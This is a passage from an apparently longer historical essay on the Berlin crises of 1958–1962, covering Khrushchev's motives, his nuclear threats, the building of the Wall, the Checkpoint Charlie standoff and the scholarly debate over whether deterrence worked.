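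The American advantage, whatever it was worth in 1961, did not last. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson, who now directed the subcommittee, told Kennedy that neither country could avoid very severe damage in a full nuclear exchange, even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". Johnson thought this made nuclear war impossible as long as rational men controlled governments. Rusk was less sure, and said that if both sides believed that neither would use nuclear weapons, one of them might be tempted to push the other too far.

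## What did Khrushchev want, and why did he stop short?

Four days after Khrushchev opened the crisis in November 1958, the American, British and French ambassadors in Moscow met to work out why he had done it. Thompson, the American ambassador, cabled Washington that all three thought Khrushchev was worried about East Germany's growing weakness and West Germany's growing military strength. The West German ambassador believed Khrushchev wanted to strengthen his position before a Communist Party congress, but the other three saw no sign that Khrushchev needed to.

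The ambassadors based their guess on little more than a speech. Since the early 1990s, historians have read Soviet and East German records of what communist leaders told each other, and their findings largely support that guess. Historians still disagree about which of the two worries mattered more and how far Khrushchev was also using his missiles to win recognition and respect.

### An ally that might collapse

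Harrison (1993), in *Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'*, gives most weight to East Germany. She used East German and Soviet archives to trace Ulbricht's influence in Moscow, and concluded that "the tail wagged the dog" far more than Western governments realised. Ulbricht depended on Soviet soldiers and money, but his weakness gave him leverage because Khrushchev could not let him fail. Khrushchev believed that a communist collapse in East Germany would discredit the Soviet system and deprive the Soviet army of its forward position against NATO. Harrison found that Ulbricht introduced important Berlin policies without first telling the Soviets, and that Khrushchev worried that he would sabotage a settlement with the West.

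Fyodor Burlatsky, a party official who often travelled abroad with Khrushchev, said at a Harvard meeting in 1988 that Ulbricht wrote or telephoned at least two or three times a month to demand support (transcribed in Gould 2003, *Living in the Question?*). Burlatsky thought Khrushchev most feared another revolt like the Hungarian one of 1956, which would have ended his reforms at home.

Ulbricht described East Germany's economic problems to Khrushchev in Moscow on 1 August 1961. The Soviet notes appear in translation in the Wilson Center's *Notes on the Conversation of Comrade N.S. Khrushchev with Comrade W. Ulbricht* (1961). Ulbricht said that East Germans had been unable to buy potatoes for two months and that his government was rationing butter. People had two billion marks more to spend than the shops had goods to sell. He needed to freeze wages and raise some prices, but this would not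 solve the problem while unhappy workers could leave through Berlin. He also owed West German suppliers 100 million marks for shoes, and they had threatened to stop deliveries if he did not pay by 15 August.

Khrushchev offered Soviet engineers, who "won't run away", to replace those who had fled. He also scolded Ulbricht about the vegetables and recommended maize. When Ulbricht objected that maize did not grow in the GDR, Khrushchev replied that he, not Ulbricht, was the expert on maize.

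Ulbricht does not seem to be directing Soviet policy in this conversation. He could force Khrushchev to deal with East Germany's problems, but Khrushchev chose the solution. Ulbricht had claimed the right to control civilian flights to West Berlin before the crisis began, and Khrushchev never risked giving him that control.

### West Germany and the bomb

Trachtenberg argues that Khrushchev cared less about Berlin itself than about West Germany getting its own nuclear weapons. On this view, he wanted the Western powers to restrain West Germany, and he put pressure on West Berlin because that was where he could hurt them most.

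Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, found some support for this in the Soviet archives. In the spring of 1957 Adenauer and his foreign minister told the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Smirnov, that they were about to adopt a nuclear armament programme. Khrushchev sent a harsh note and cut off his confidential channel to Adenauer. On 5 October 1958, less than two months before the ultimatum, Smirnov told Ulbricht that atomic armament was "now legalized" in West Germany. Smirnov hoped that the two communist governments could delay the build-up of the West German army by two or three years.

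Soviet leaders also raised the subject with Americans. When Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, visited Dulles in January 1959, he accused Adenauer of wanting to annex the GDR, stay in NATO and continue "atomic rearmament", according to the State Department record. Kaysen told his White House colleagues in August 1961 that he thought the Soviet fear was genuine and that Eastern European governments shared it.

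The timing fits this explanation less well. Zubok notes that Soviet anxiety about West German nuclear weapons eased somewhat in the summer of 1958, after de Gaulle cancelled a joint French and West German nuclear project, yet Khrushchev issued his ultimatum that November. Turning West Berlin into a "free city" would not have kept nuclear weapons out of West Germany. Khrushchev and Ulbricht discussed potatoes, steel, ship engines and the border in their long talk on 1 August 1961, but did not mention West German nuclear weapons.

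To Khrushchev, a stronger West Germany made a failing East Germany more dangerous, whether or not the West Germans had nuclear weapons. In November 1956 Valentin Falin, a Soviet analyst, warned that if West Germany settled its border dispute with Poland, the Poles would no longer have a reason to host Soviet troops. East Germany would then be isolated and open to subversion. On 4 August 1961 Khrushchev similarly warned Warsaw Pact leaders that if East Germany disappeared, the West German army would move up to the Polish and Czechoslovak borders.

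### Long trousers

Khrushchev also wanted the Western powers to accept the results of the Second World War and treat the Soviet Union as an equal. He asked Eisenhower for this politely in September 1959. According to the State Department record, he said the United States did not have to recognise the GDR legally, as long as both sides accepted that two German states existed and promised not to change either one by force. He wanted a solution that would damage neither country's prestige. He also complained that the Americans had made a peace treaty with Japan without the Soviet Union, and said he was not planning to act alone over Germany.

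Khrushchev was less polite among allies, telling them on 4 August 1961 that Western leaders behaved like a father threatening to pull a toddler's ears, although the Soviet Union now wore "long trousers, not short ones" (Wilson Center, *Excerpts from Khrushchev's Comments at Conference of First Secretaries*, 1961). In 1988, Burlatsky similarly described him as having an inferiority complex towards the United States.

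In *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali argue that Khrushchev knew his country was weaker than the United States and tried to make up for it with missile threats. In their account, he hoped to frighten the West into a settlement that would let him spend less on the armed forces. They used notes of meetings of the Presidium, the Soviet party's ruling committee.

Khrushchev's wish for respect explains his methods better than his choice of Berlin. He could have sought respect in many other disputes, but only the Berlin dispute involved an ally that was losing its doctors and engineers. East Germans had been leaving for years, however, and his missiles help to explain why he acted in 1958. Once he had issued a public ultimatum, his prestige became a reason to continue. Thompson warned on 27 May 1961 that Khrushchev had "so deeply committed" his prestige that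 he might not accept a completely negative Western answer (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1961).

### The rockets will fly

Gromyko publicly made one of the first nuclear threats of the crisis. He warned in the last days of 1958 that if the West tried to force its way through to Berlin, war would "inevitably spread to the American continent", according to Time's *Foreign Relations Out of the Corner*.

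Khrushchev preferred to make his threats over lunch or dinner. On 23 June 1959, during the break in the Geneva conference, he met Averell Harriman, a former governor of New York and wartime American ambassador in Moscow. Harriman's companion took notes, which the embassy sent to Washington in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Khrushchev said he was determined to "liquidate" Western rights in Berlin, and that in a war he would swallow the 11,000 Western troops there in one gulp. He said one bomb would be enough for Bonn and the Ruhr, "and that is all of Germany". If the Americans started a war, he added, "we may die but the rockets will fly automatically".

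With that last remark, Khrushchev was claiming to have left himself no choice, like the builders of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. He gave Harriman no reason to believe it. He also spent the evening smiling and proposing toasts in cognac, and he blocked the door for 15 minutes to stop Harriman from leaving, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Visit to the Soviet Union of W. Averell Harriman*.

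Back in Washington, Harriman told Herter that Khrushchev's performance was "all bluff". He noted that Khrushchev claimed he could destroy European cities and American bases overseas, but said he would need to spend 30 billion roubles on missiles over the next five or six years to be able to destroy American industry. Harriman concluded, correctly, that the Soviets had little confidence in their long-range missiles. He asked officials to keep this secret, because Europeans might be alarmed to learn that Americans felt safe when Europe was not. He also thought Khrushchev might go too far, because Khrushchev believed a treaty would force the West to make the first military move.

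Only two days after threatening Harriman, Khrushchev suggested an interim arrangement that would avoid any appearance of an ultimatum, Thompson reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

Khrushchev made threats more often in 1961. According to the Atlantic Council, he shocked Rusk at the Vienna summit in June by using the word "war", which diplomats normally avoid. In late July, just after Kennedy's television speech, he hosted John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, at his house on the Black Sea and told him that if Kennedy started a war he would probably be the last president of the United States. In early August he told the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, that because of the American bases in Italy, "we consider you as our hostages". He repeated both threats to his allies on 4 August.

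The threat to Fanfani was the more believable of the two because Soviet medium-range missiles could easily reach Italy. As Italy's prime minister, Fanfani had good reason to urge caution on Washington. Khrushchev could frighten allies whose support Kennedy needed, whether or not he could destroy Chicago.

### The biggest bomb

Khrushchev told McCloy that his scientists had suggested building a bomb equal to 100 million tons of TNT and wanted to test it, according to a Wilson Center record of the conversation. He said he had told the scientists that the Americans might resume testing first, which would help him.

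Khrushchev resumed nuclear tests before the Americans did. Both countries had stopped testing in late 1958, but at the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would start again, and it set off dozens of explosions over the next two months. On 30 October a Soviet bomber dropped a weapon of about 50 megatons over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It remains the largest man-made explosion, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

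The bomb was too heavy for any Soviet missile in service, so the air force had to modify a bomber to carry it. As a weapon, it added little to a force that could already destroy European cities. It was a good way to frighten people, but Soviet weapon designers had also wanted tests for reasons unconnected with Berlin. Khrushchev had already dropped his deadline by the time it exploded.

### Did he expect the Americans to fight?

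American officials spent much of 1961 guessing whether Khrushchev believed their threats. Burlatsky thought 98 or 99% of Soviets did not believe the United States would use nuclear weapons to protect Berlin, and he said Khrushchev saw no danger of nuclear war until the Cuban crisis. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet affairs in Kennedy's State Department, replied that officials in Washington had worried about exactly this disbelief.

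Burlatsky was recalling events from 27 years earlier, but the Presidium notes partly support him. According to Fursenko and Naftali, Khrushchev told his colleagues on 26 May 1961, a week before the Vienna summit, that there was more than a 95% probability that signing the treaty would not lead to war. He was therefore willing to accept a risk of up to 5%. In the imaginary contest over Berlin, the challenger presses on when the risk is 5% and stops when it is about 9%.

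He sounded confident on 4 August as well, when he told his allies that the West had turned out to be less tough than he had expected, and that Kennedy had tried to frighten them with his television speech "and then got scared himself". He said that atomic weapons would decide a modern war, so one American division more or less made no difference, and it was ludicrous to try to scare him with one. These remarks count against the hope of Acheson and McNamara that more divisions would make the nuclear threat easier to believe. But Khrushchev was trying to keep up his allies' courage, and he did respond to the American build-up. He had told McCloy that he would send two divisions to Germany for every one the Americans sent.

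In the same speech, Khrushchev explained why he might be wrong. He called the United States a "barely governed" state in which anything was possible, including war. He said Dulles had gone to the brink of war but could step back because nobody would suspect him of cowardice. Kennedy, he said, was an unknown and a political lightweight, and Americans would call him a coward if he did the same. Khrushchev thought a weak president might be more dangerous than a strong one because he might be unable to back down.

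Three days earlier he had dictated notes for a speech, which survive in the Wilson Center's *Summary of Comments by N. S. Khrushchev* (1961). He said he was convinced people with common sense would not start a war, but it was "impossible to make guarantees about crazy people". After describing what a thermonuclear war would do to the United States, he added that the passage should be delivered very calmly, since it was an explanation and not a threat.

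Khrushchev doubted that Kennedy would choose nuclear war, but was less sure that Kennedy was in control. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on this kind of doubt about control, though Kennedy had not created it deliberately.

### An iron ring

On 1 August Khrushchev told Ulbricht he wanted to use the tension with the West to put "an iron ring around Berlin". He said they could tell the public that the West was threatening war and sending spies. Burlatsky later said the Wall was Ulbricht's initiative, not a Soviet one. Ulbricht had complained about the open border for years, but in this conversation Khrushchev presented the plan as his own.

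Mikhail Pervukhin, the Soviet ambassador in East Berlin, had suggested controlling the border around the whole city instead of the one running through it. That would have stopped most East Germans from reaching Berlin, but East Berliners could still have walked into the western sectors and flown out. To stop them, the Soviets would have had to interfere with Western planes. Khrushchev also objected that the refugees would end up in a huge camp in West Berlin that the West would show to tourists. He preferred to close the border inside the city.

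Khrushchev insisted on secrecy because people would rush to leave if they knew the border was about to close. Ulbricht told him that the barbed wire had already arrived, that builders would wall up the doors of houses that opened into West Berlin, and that he could be ready in two weeks. Ulbricht feared a West German trade boycott and wanted to explain his economic plans to the public beforehand, but Khrushchev told him to say nothing until the guards were in place.

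Khrushchev expected little trouble from the West. Thompson had told him that the refugees were causing problems for West Germany too, and Khrushchev thought both the Americans and the West Germans would be "satisfied" with a closed border, but the West Germans were furious.

In the early hours of Sunday 13 August, East German police and construction workers began closing the crossings with barbed wire, and concrete followed within days, all on East Berlin's side of the line. Trucks and planes could still reach West Berlin, the Western garrisons stayed, and Allied officials could still enter East Berlin. To undo the closure, the Western powers would have had to send soldiers into territory the Soviets controlled. Khrushchev had found a way to stop the refugees without challenging any of Kennedy's three essentials.

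Kennedy reportedly said that "a wall is a hell of a lot better than a war". But he sent Vice President Johnson and General Clay to West Berlin, and ordered 1,500 soldiers to drive there from West Germany. Trauschweizer notes in *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie* (2006) that Kennedy's senior generals opposed the move because a few more soldiers could not make the city defensible. The Soviets let the column through, and hundreds of thousands of Berliners cheered its arrival on 20 August. American officials later told the Soviets that they disliked the Wall but had done nothing about it because they took account of the problem East Germany posed for the Soviet Union, according to a conversation printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XV, Berlin Crisis, 1962-1963*.

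### The deadline goes

On 1 August Khrushchev told Ulbricht that closing the border had to come before the peace treaty and would be "a means of pressure". He did not see it as a substitute for the treaty. Yet on 17 October, in his opening speech to the Communist Party congress in Moscow, he said that he would no longer insist on signing the treaty by the end of the year, because the Western powers were showing some willingness to settle the question. In the same speech he announced that a 50-megaton bomb would probably complete the test series.

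He had some grounds for this explanation. Gromyko and Rusk had begun exploratory talks on 21 September, and Khrushchev and Kennedy were exchanging long private letters. But the Wall had also changed what he could gain from the treaty. His most urgent reason for wanting it had been to stop the refugees, and the Wall had now done that. He still wanted recognition for the GDR and control over the access routes, but these could wait.

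The treaty would also have been expensive, even without a war. Khrushchev had predicted to Ulbricht that the West would respond to it with an embargo, and had asked him, "Then what will we do?" The GDR bought all its special steel plate from West Germany. On 4 August Khrushchev told his allies that he doubted the Western powers would try to fight their way into Berlin, but he put the chance of an economic blockade of the GDR, and perhaps of the whole Eastern bloc, at "fifty-fifty". Other communist governments would have had to help pay for it, and he already expected the Poles to grumble that Germans lived better than they did.

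Suppose that, in the earlier example, the Wall had already given the challenger 6 of the 10 units of gain, so the treaty would add only 4. The highest acceptable risk would fall from about 9% to 4/104, or about 4%. A 5% risk, which had seemed worth taking in May, would now be too high, even if Khrushchev's opinion of Kennedy had not changed.

### Sixteen hours at Checkpoint Charlie

Ten days after Khrushchev dropped the deadline, American and Soviet tanks aimed their guns at each other in the middle of Berlin. The dispute was again about identification papers. Since 1945, Western officials had driven into East Berlin without showing them. After the border closed, East German police controlled the crossing these officials used on Friedrichstrasse, which the Americans called Checkpoint Charlie.

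General Clay had returned to the city on 19 September as Kennedy's special representative. He wanted to prove that the Soviets, not the East Germans, were in charge. According to one of his aides, he thought he had to make the crisis dangerous enough that Khrushchev would restrain Ulbricht. He flew by helicopter to Steinstücken, a tiny American-sector village surrounded by East German territory, and stationed three military policemen there. He also had a replica section of the Wall built so that American soldiers could practise knocking it down. The American army commander in Europe, General Bruce Clarke, stopped the practice as soon as he heard about it, but Soviet intelligence had already found out.

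On the evening of 22 October East German police stopped Allan Lightner, the senior American diplomat in Berlin, on his way to the opera in East Berlin with his wife. He refused to show his papers, and armed American soldiers eventually walked him through. A Soviet officer apologised, but the police stopped more Americans over the next three days. On 25 October the Americans brought up ten tanks and used jeeps to escort two officers across. That evening a Reuters journalist counted 30 Soviet tanks approaching the area. The next day Clay proposed a quick raid into East Berlin, "tearing down parts of the Wall as we return". Rusk refused because he saw no national purpose in it.

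On the afternoon of 27 October the American tanks left the checkpoint, but they returned within 15 minutes because seven Soviet tanks had moved up to the border. The Soviet tanks withdrew, but Marshal Ivan Konev, on Khrushchev's orders, soon sent ten forward to face the ten American ones. An American tank commander worried that a nervous soldier might fire, or that a driver might accidentally step on the accelerator.

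Clay was delighted and called a press conference to announce that the Soviet tanks had proved East German sovereignty was a fiction. Just before 5 p.m. Berlin time, he assured Kennedy by telephone that he would not send soldiers across without asking first. During another call that night, Clay learned that 20 more Soviet tanks were on their way, enough to match the total number of American tanks in the city. He took this as a sign that the Soviets were being careful not to exceed American strength. Kennedy said that many of his advisers had lost their nerve but he had not.

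Meanwhile the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, contacted Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who worked as a press attaché in Washington. Arthur Schlesinger later recalled that Kennedy used him to ask Khrushchev to remove his tanks within 24 hours. On the morning of 28 October, after a standoff of about 16 hours, the Soviet tanks pulled back and the American tanks followed. It is still uncertain what, if anything, Robert Kennedy offered in return.

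Rusk blamed the confrontation on Clay's "macho inclinations", and most historians have agreed that Clay exceeded his instructions. Trauschweizer shows that Kennedy knew more than this suggests. Kennedy discussed Clay's ideas with his advisers on 14 October, and four days later Rusk passed on the president's instructions. These allowed two or three tanks to break through if the East Germans barred the crossing. But the tanks were to remove the barrier and withdraw at once, not wait for Soviet tanks to appear.

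Clay was probably right that Khrushchev did not want a war, but he could not know how the Soviets would interpret a particular move. They had learned that American soldiers were practising how to demolish the Wall, so they had reason to think that the tanks had come to do it. Clay had in fact just proposed knocking down parts of it. If the Americans had tried, Khrushchev would have had to fight or lose his solution to the refugee problem, so the confrontation was dangerous even if neither government wanted a war.

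### Filling the glass

Khrushchev kept up the pressure without setting another deadline. According to Fursenko and Naftali, he told the Presidium on 8 January 1962 to act like someone filling a glass until the liquid bulges above the rim but does not spill.

In February the Soviets announced they were temporarily reserving parts of the air corridors to West Berlin for military exercises. Soviet planes also flew close to Western ones and dropped strips of metal foil to confuse radar. Clay wanted fighters to escort the airliners, but Kennedy followed Norstad's more cautious advice. Trauschweizer says that the two sides eventually agreed to keep the corridors open only above 10,000 feet, and that Clay considered this a needless surrender of Western rights. The harassment ended in the spring. Clay left Berlin in May, after nearly a million people cheered him at a rally.

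Soviet interference with flights to West Berlin was a better example of salami tactics than Khrushchev's deadlines. No president would start a war over a few thousand feet of altitude in an air corridor, and Khrushchev could stop the interference at any time without having to explain why. But a pilot who misjudged a close pass could have killed a planeload of civilians.

Khrushchev also kept mentioning his weapons. On 25 July 1962 he told Thompson that he had recently watched submarines fire missiles from underwater. According to the National Security Archive, he said he did not want to scare anyone, but the new equipment was "terrifying".

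### Berlin and Cuba

When Khrushchev described his submarines to Thompson, the first Soviet ships were already on their way to Cuba with soldiers and equipment. Ships carrying nuclear missiles followed from late August. In September the Soviet government said talks on Berlin could wait until after the American congressional elections in November. It expected the missiles to be ready by then.

Harrison notes that Kennedy thought Berlin might have been a key factor in the Soviet decision to send missiles to Cuba. He also feared that Khrushchev would respond to a US attack on Cuba by taking West Berlin. When he announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, he warned the Soviet Union against any hostile move towards West Berliners.

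The evidence from the Soviet side is thinner. Khrushchev said that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba, and he also wanted to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles. Missiles in Cuba would also have strengthened his position in a new dispute over Berlin, because he could have threatened American cities with weapons that worked. But he had reason to want them even without a plan for Berlin. When Vasily Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister, suggested putting pressure on West Berlin during the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev angrily refused. His aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled him saying that he was trying to get out of one adventure and did not want to jump into another.

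According to Burlatsky, Khrushchev believed that nuclear war was possible over Cuba, which he had never believed about Berlin, and he came away from the Cuban crisis with much more respect for Kennedy. Garthoff thought the outcome in Cuba prevented what might have been another Berlin crisis in 1963.

### How the dispute ended

In January 1963 Khrushchev told an East German party congress in Berlin that the peace treaty had become less urgent since the building of the Wall. Small incidents continued, and that autumn Soviet soldiers twice held up American convoys on the autobahn in an argument about whether the Americans had to get out of their trucks to be counted. In June 1964 Khrushchev finally signed a treaty with Ulbricht, but it was a friendship treaty that did not change Western rights. His colleagues removed him from power four months later.

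The four powers settled the question of access only after West Germany changed its policy. Willy Brandt, who had been mayor of West Berlin when the Wall went up, became chancellor in 1969, and in 1970 he signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland that accepted the existing borders. On 3 September 1971 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed the Quadripartite Agreement on Berlin. They could not agree on the city's legal status, so in the general provisions they called it "the relevant area".

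In an agreement that took effect in June 1972, the Soviet Union promised that civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin would be "unimpeded". The Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not part of West Germany, although the two could maintain and develop their ties. West Germany and the GDR signed a treaty that December, and the United States opened diplomatic relations with the GDR in 1974. Khrushchev's successors won much of the recognition he had demanded, but Western troops stayed in Berlin.

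The two German governments worked out the details of the traffic themselves. East German guards issued visas to West German travellers at the checkpoints, usually without making them leave their cars, and the West German government paid the fees in a yearly lump sum. Soviet officers continued to check the papers of American, British and French military convoys until 1990.

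## Did the nuclear threats protect West Berlin?

When Khrushchev lost power in 1964, he had achieved little of what he demanded in November 1958. Western troops were still in West Berlin, Soviet officers were still at the checkpoints, and he had not signed the treaty that was supposed to end Western rights. He had not imposed a blockade like Stalin's in 1948. But he had issued two ultimatums, held up convoys, harassed airliners and approved the Wall despite the danger of nuclear war.

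Eisenhower and Kennedy never threatened war over most of the things they failed to prevent. Neither proposed using nuclear weapons in response to a diplomatic note, and Kennedy's three essentials did not include the boundary where the Wall was built, so it would be unfair to count the notes and the Wall as plain failures of a nuclear threat. Still, both presidents would much rather have avoided a four-year crisis.

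### Success and failure at once

George and Smoke call American deterrence in 1958 and 1959 successful but "incomplete". Khrushchev did not seize the city or close the roads. But by threatening to change who controlled the roads, he drew the Western powers into talks on Berlin and won an invitation to the United States. He also got Eisenhower to agree to a summit, which Eisenhower had opposed since 1957. Dulles put together some minor concessions, which the Soviets turned down, apparently because they expected to get more later.

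George and Smoke trace this mixed result to the fact that both sides cared intensely about the dispute, which was unusual. A challenger with only a mild interest in a city may give up when seizing it proves too dangerous, but Khrushchev cared enough to look for a safer method. By George and Smoke's account, Soviet leaders would accept even a fairly high risk if they could reduce it whenever they liked. The note of November 1958 gave them that control because it was vague about what would happen after six months, and almost any conversation with the West could count as the negotiations it demanded.

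To win with nuclear threats, Khrushchev had to persuade Western leaders that he wanted to change the city's status more than they wanted to keep it. They partly believed that he had caught up in strategic weapons, but never that he cared more about Berlin than they did.

George and Smoke also blame Washington for staying silent for nearly two weeks after Khrushchev's speech of 10 November. This is a little unfair, because the State Department's spokesman said that same day that the three powers would fight if necessary. But Eisenhower deliberately said nothing, because he did not want to seem "edgy". On 14 November Soviet soldiers held three American army trucks outside Berlin for eight and a half hours. Norstad wanted to send a test convoy and, if the Soviets stopped it, rescue it with as little force as possible. Eisenhower instead suspended all convoys while he consulted the allies. He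 could have sent Khrushchev a quick private warning at little risk. Even so, George and Smoke find it hard to imagine any American policy that would have prevented the Soviet threats as well as Soviet action.

Researchers can reasonably disagree about who won the Berlin crises when they have to give each one a single label. The International Crisis Behavior project, a database of international crises, records no winner for 1958 and a Soviet victory for 1961, according to a table by the political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional military threats between nuclear powers, lists both as Soviet failures. The 1961 crisis counts as a Soviet victory if the important result was that Khrushchev stopped the refugees, and as a Soviet failure if it was that the United States refused to leave West Berlin.

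### Six explanations

Historians and political scientists have offered at least six reasons why Khrushchev did not go further. Each implies something different about when he would have pressed his demands and when he would have retreated.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| American nuclear superiority | Khrushchev is bolder when he thinks the gap is closing, and more careful once the Americans show that they know about their lead |
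| Fear of war on both sides | Both governments avoid shooting and look for talks, whatever the balance of weapons |
| The West's greater stake | Khrushchev retreats on the issues the West cares about more, and gets his way on the others |
| The conventional build-up | He retreats after the extra Western troops become available |
| The Wall as a substitute | He presses hard while refugees are leaving, and eases off once they cannot |
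| A Soviet bluff | He retreats as each deadline approaches, without having seriously prepared to act |

### The first retreat

Khrushchev gave up his first deadline in 1959, two years before the Wall and Kennedy's build-up, so neither can explain that retreat. Eisenhower was cutting his army at the time, and many Americans feared they were falling behind in missiles. The 1959 retreat is easier to interpret than the one in 1961 because it has fewer possible causes.

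Khrushchev's retreat also began early. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), which uses Soviet archives to study his thinking about nuclear war, dates his backtracking to January 1959, when he sent Mikoyan to tell the White House that the demand was "not an ultimatum". On 11 February he told the Presidium that he was prepared to let the West keep some troops in West Berlin, under certain restrictions. Later that month he told Macmillan that the deadline could just as well be 27 June or 27 August. Eisenhower did not give his television address on Berlin until 16 March, so his public warnings that month cannot have started the retreat. However, Khrushchev already knew in general terms that the United States had promised to defend the city.

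Craig and Radchenko think Khrushchev retreated because he feared causing a nuclear war. In 1954 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic bomb project, told him that such a war would annihilate both sides. The Soviet hydrogen bomb test of November 1955 excited and horrified the leadership, and by early 1956 Khrushchev had decided that another world war was unacceptable. He kept making nuclear threats because he thought they worked. For example, he believed that a Soviet threat had made Britain and France stop their attack on Egypt in 1956, although they stopped for other reasons. But he put the chance of war over Berlin at about 5%, and he was never comfortable with that risk.

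To argue that the Western position in Berlin was not worth a nuclear war, Khrushchev told McCloy a favorite story in July 1961, about an officer who broke wind at a ball and was so ashamed that he shot himself. Craig and Radchenko note that Khrushchev also had to ask himself whether Berlin was worth a nuclear war, since he would have risked one to remove what he saw as an indignity.

If both sides were afraid, though, it is unclear why Khrushchev was the one who gave way. If he had handed the checkpoints to the GDR, the West would have had to accept the East German stamps or start a fight, and Western fear of war would have helped him. He must also have thought that Western leaders might fight. The Western stake in Berlin is therefore part of the explanation, because he had little reason to expect them to risk a war over something they hardly cared about.

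American superiority is less convincing as a cause in 1959. Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had, and his General Staff told him that he would need 300 ICBMs to destroy the United States completely. But he came home from his American tour that September thinking that Eisenhower would find even one nuclear explosion in an American city unacceptable. In December he proposed cutting the armed forces by 1 to 1.5 million men, arguing that Soviet nuclear weapons were already enough to deter an attack. He probably would not have done that if he had felt dangerously inferior. But he was also trying to save money, so he had a reason to exaggerate how safe the country was. By 1962 he was worried enough about his shortage of long-range missiles to put shorter-range ones in Cuba.

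The superiority explanation also has trouble accounting for the earlier blockade. Stalin cut off the city in 1948 though he had no atomic bomb, while Khrushchev, who had hydrogen bombs in 1958, did not. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Berlin Crises*, observe that atomic weapons neither deterred Stalin from starting the blockade nor played a role in ending it. A defender of the explanation could answer that Truman made no explicit nuclear threat and so never used his advantage.

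### The second retreat

Khrushchev's retreat on 17 October 1961, when he dropped his December deadline, is harder to explain because so much had changed by then. The Wall was up, American reinforcements were on their way and Rusk had begun talking to Gromyko.

Gilpatric's speech came four days after Khrushchev's retreat, so it cannot explain it. Soviet intelligence might have learned earlier that the Americans had counted Soviet missiles, but there is no good evidence that it did. Khrushchev also did not become noticeably more careful after the speech. Within a week Soviet tanks were facing American ones at Checkpoint Charlie, and in February Soviet pilots began harassing planes in the air corridors.

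The conventional build-up does not explain Khrushchev's retreat much better, given its timing. The Wilson Center essay *From Plowshares to Swords* credits Kennedy's additional forces with making Khrushchev back down, but the Wilson Center also quotes a congressional budget report that dates most of the improvement to later years. Spending on equipment for general-purpose forces was 40% higher from 1962 to 1969 than in the previous eight years, and NATO needed five years to improve its forces by as much as 80%.

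Khrushchev first responded to the crisis that summer by strengthening his forces with a 30% increase in the defence budget, according to the CIA's *Berlin Crisis Chronology* (1961). Kennedy called up about 150,000 reservists that year. The call-up may have persuaded Khrushchev that Kennedy was serious, even though the new soldiers could not have held the autobahn. For 1961, it therefore goes too far to call the American shift to flexible response almost entirely rhetorical, as a reviewer summarising the historian Francis Gavin's work does in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XV 1*.

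The Wall fits the timing best. Vasquez and Owsiak treat it as the end of the immediate crisis, because it stopped the refugees. But the Wall cannot explain why Khrushchev retreated in 1959, when the border was still open, or why he was still pressuring the city in 1962. It is also a weak alternative to deterrence, because the danger of war helps to explain why Khrushchev chose to build a wall on his own side of the line instead of interfering with Western planes.

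Khrushchev also worried about trade. He put the chance of a Western economic blockade at about 50% and the chance of war at less than 5%. If the risk of war was 5%, a blockade would have carried the same expected loss as war if it did a tenth as much damage. As far as anyone knows, Khrushchev never made this calculation, and losing Moscow would have differed in kind from losing West German steel. But a leader who thought war very unlikely could have put off the treaty for mostly economic reasons.

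Finally, Khrushchev may have been bluffing all along. According to Gould, Martin Hillenbrand, who ran the State Department's office of German affairs, told an interviewer that American officials were always puzzled about how seriously to take Khrushchev's rhetoric. Khrushchev's early retreat in 1959 suggests he was bluffing. But in 1961 he discussed the treaty in private with the Presidium, Ulbricht and his other allies as something he meant to sign, and worried about how to pay for it.

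Khrushchev may have been deterred even if he was bluffing. He wanted the GDR to control the access routes to West Berlin and could have imposed this quickly. If he never went beyond threats because acting was too dangerous, then deterrence worked.

### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis gave Khrushchev a strong reason to move against West Berlin, where his army had the advantage. According to a History News Network review of a book by Voorhees, he and Kennedy both knew that the United States had about twenty times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and both avoided any sign that they wanted to change the city's status. Supporters of the superiority explanation can point to this restraint. But Kennedy was also careful despite his lead in warheads, partly because he feared that an attack on Cuba would lead to the loss of West Berlin. His caution fits better with a fear of war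 that both leaders shared.

### What happens when researchers count crises

Richard Betts's *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) uses documents to compare about a dozen Cold War crises, including the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961. Betts concluded that American presidents were not consciously bluffing when they made nuclear threats, but were not prepared to face the consequences if the threats failed. He also disputed the idea that the United States had been fairly safe from nuclear attack in the 1950s. If he is right, presidents cannot have drawn much confidence from having more weapons than the Soviet Union.

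Kroenig (2013) reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, a statistical analysis of 52 pairs of opposing countries in nuclear crises. He found that the country with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional forces and for the possibility that countries choose which nuclear crises to enter. In his view, a country with nuclear superiority is willing to run a higher risk of war. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimated that such countries were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

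Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in 2013 that Kroenig's 52 pairs of states came from only 20 crises, and that the side with nuclear superiority had won 10 of these, which they compared to tossing a coin. The comparison is misleading, because nobody won eight of the other ten crises. The inferior side won outright only twice, in Angola in 1975 and in Berlin in 1961.

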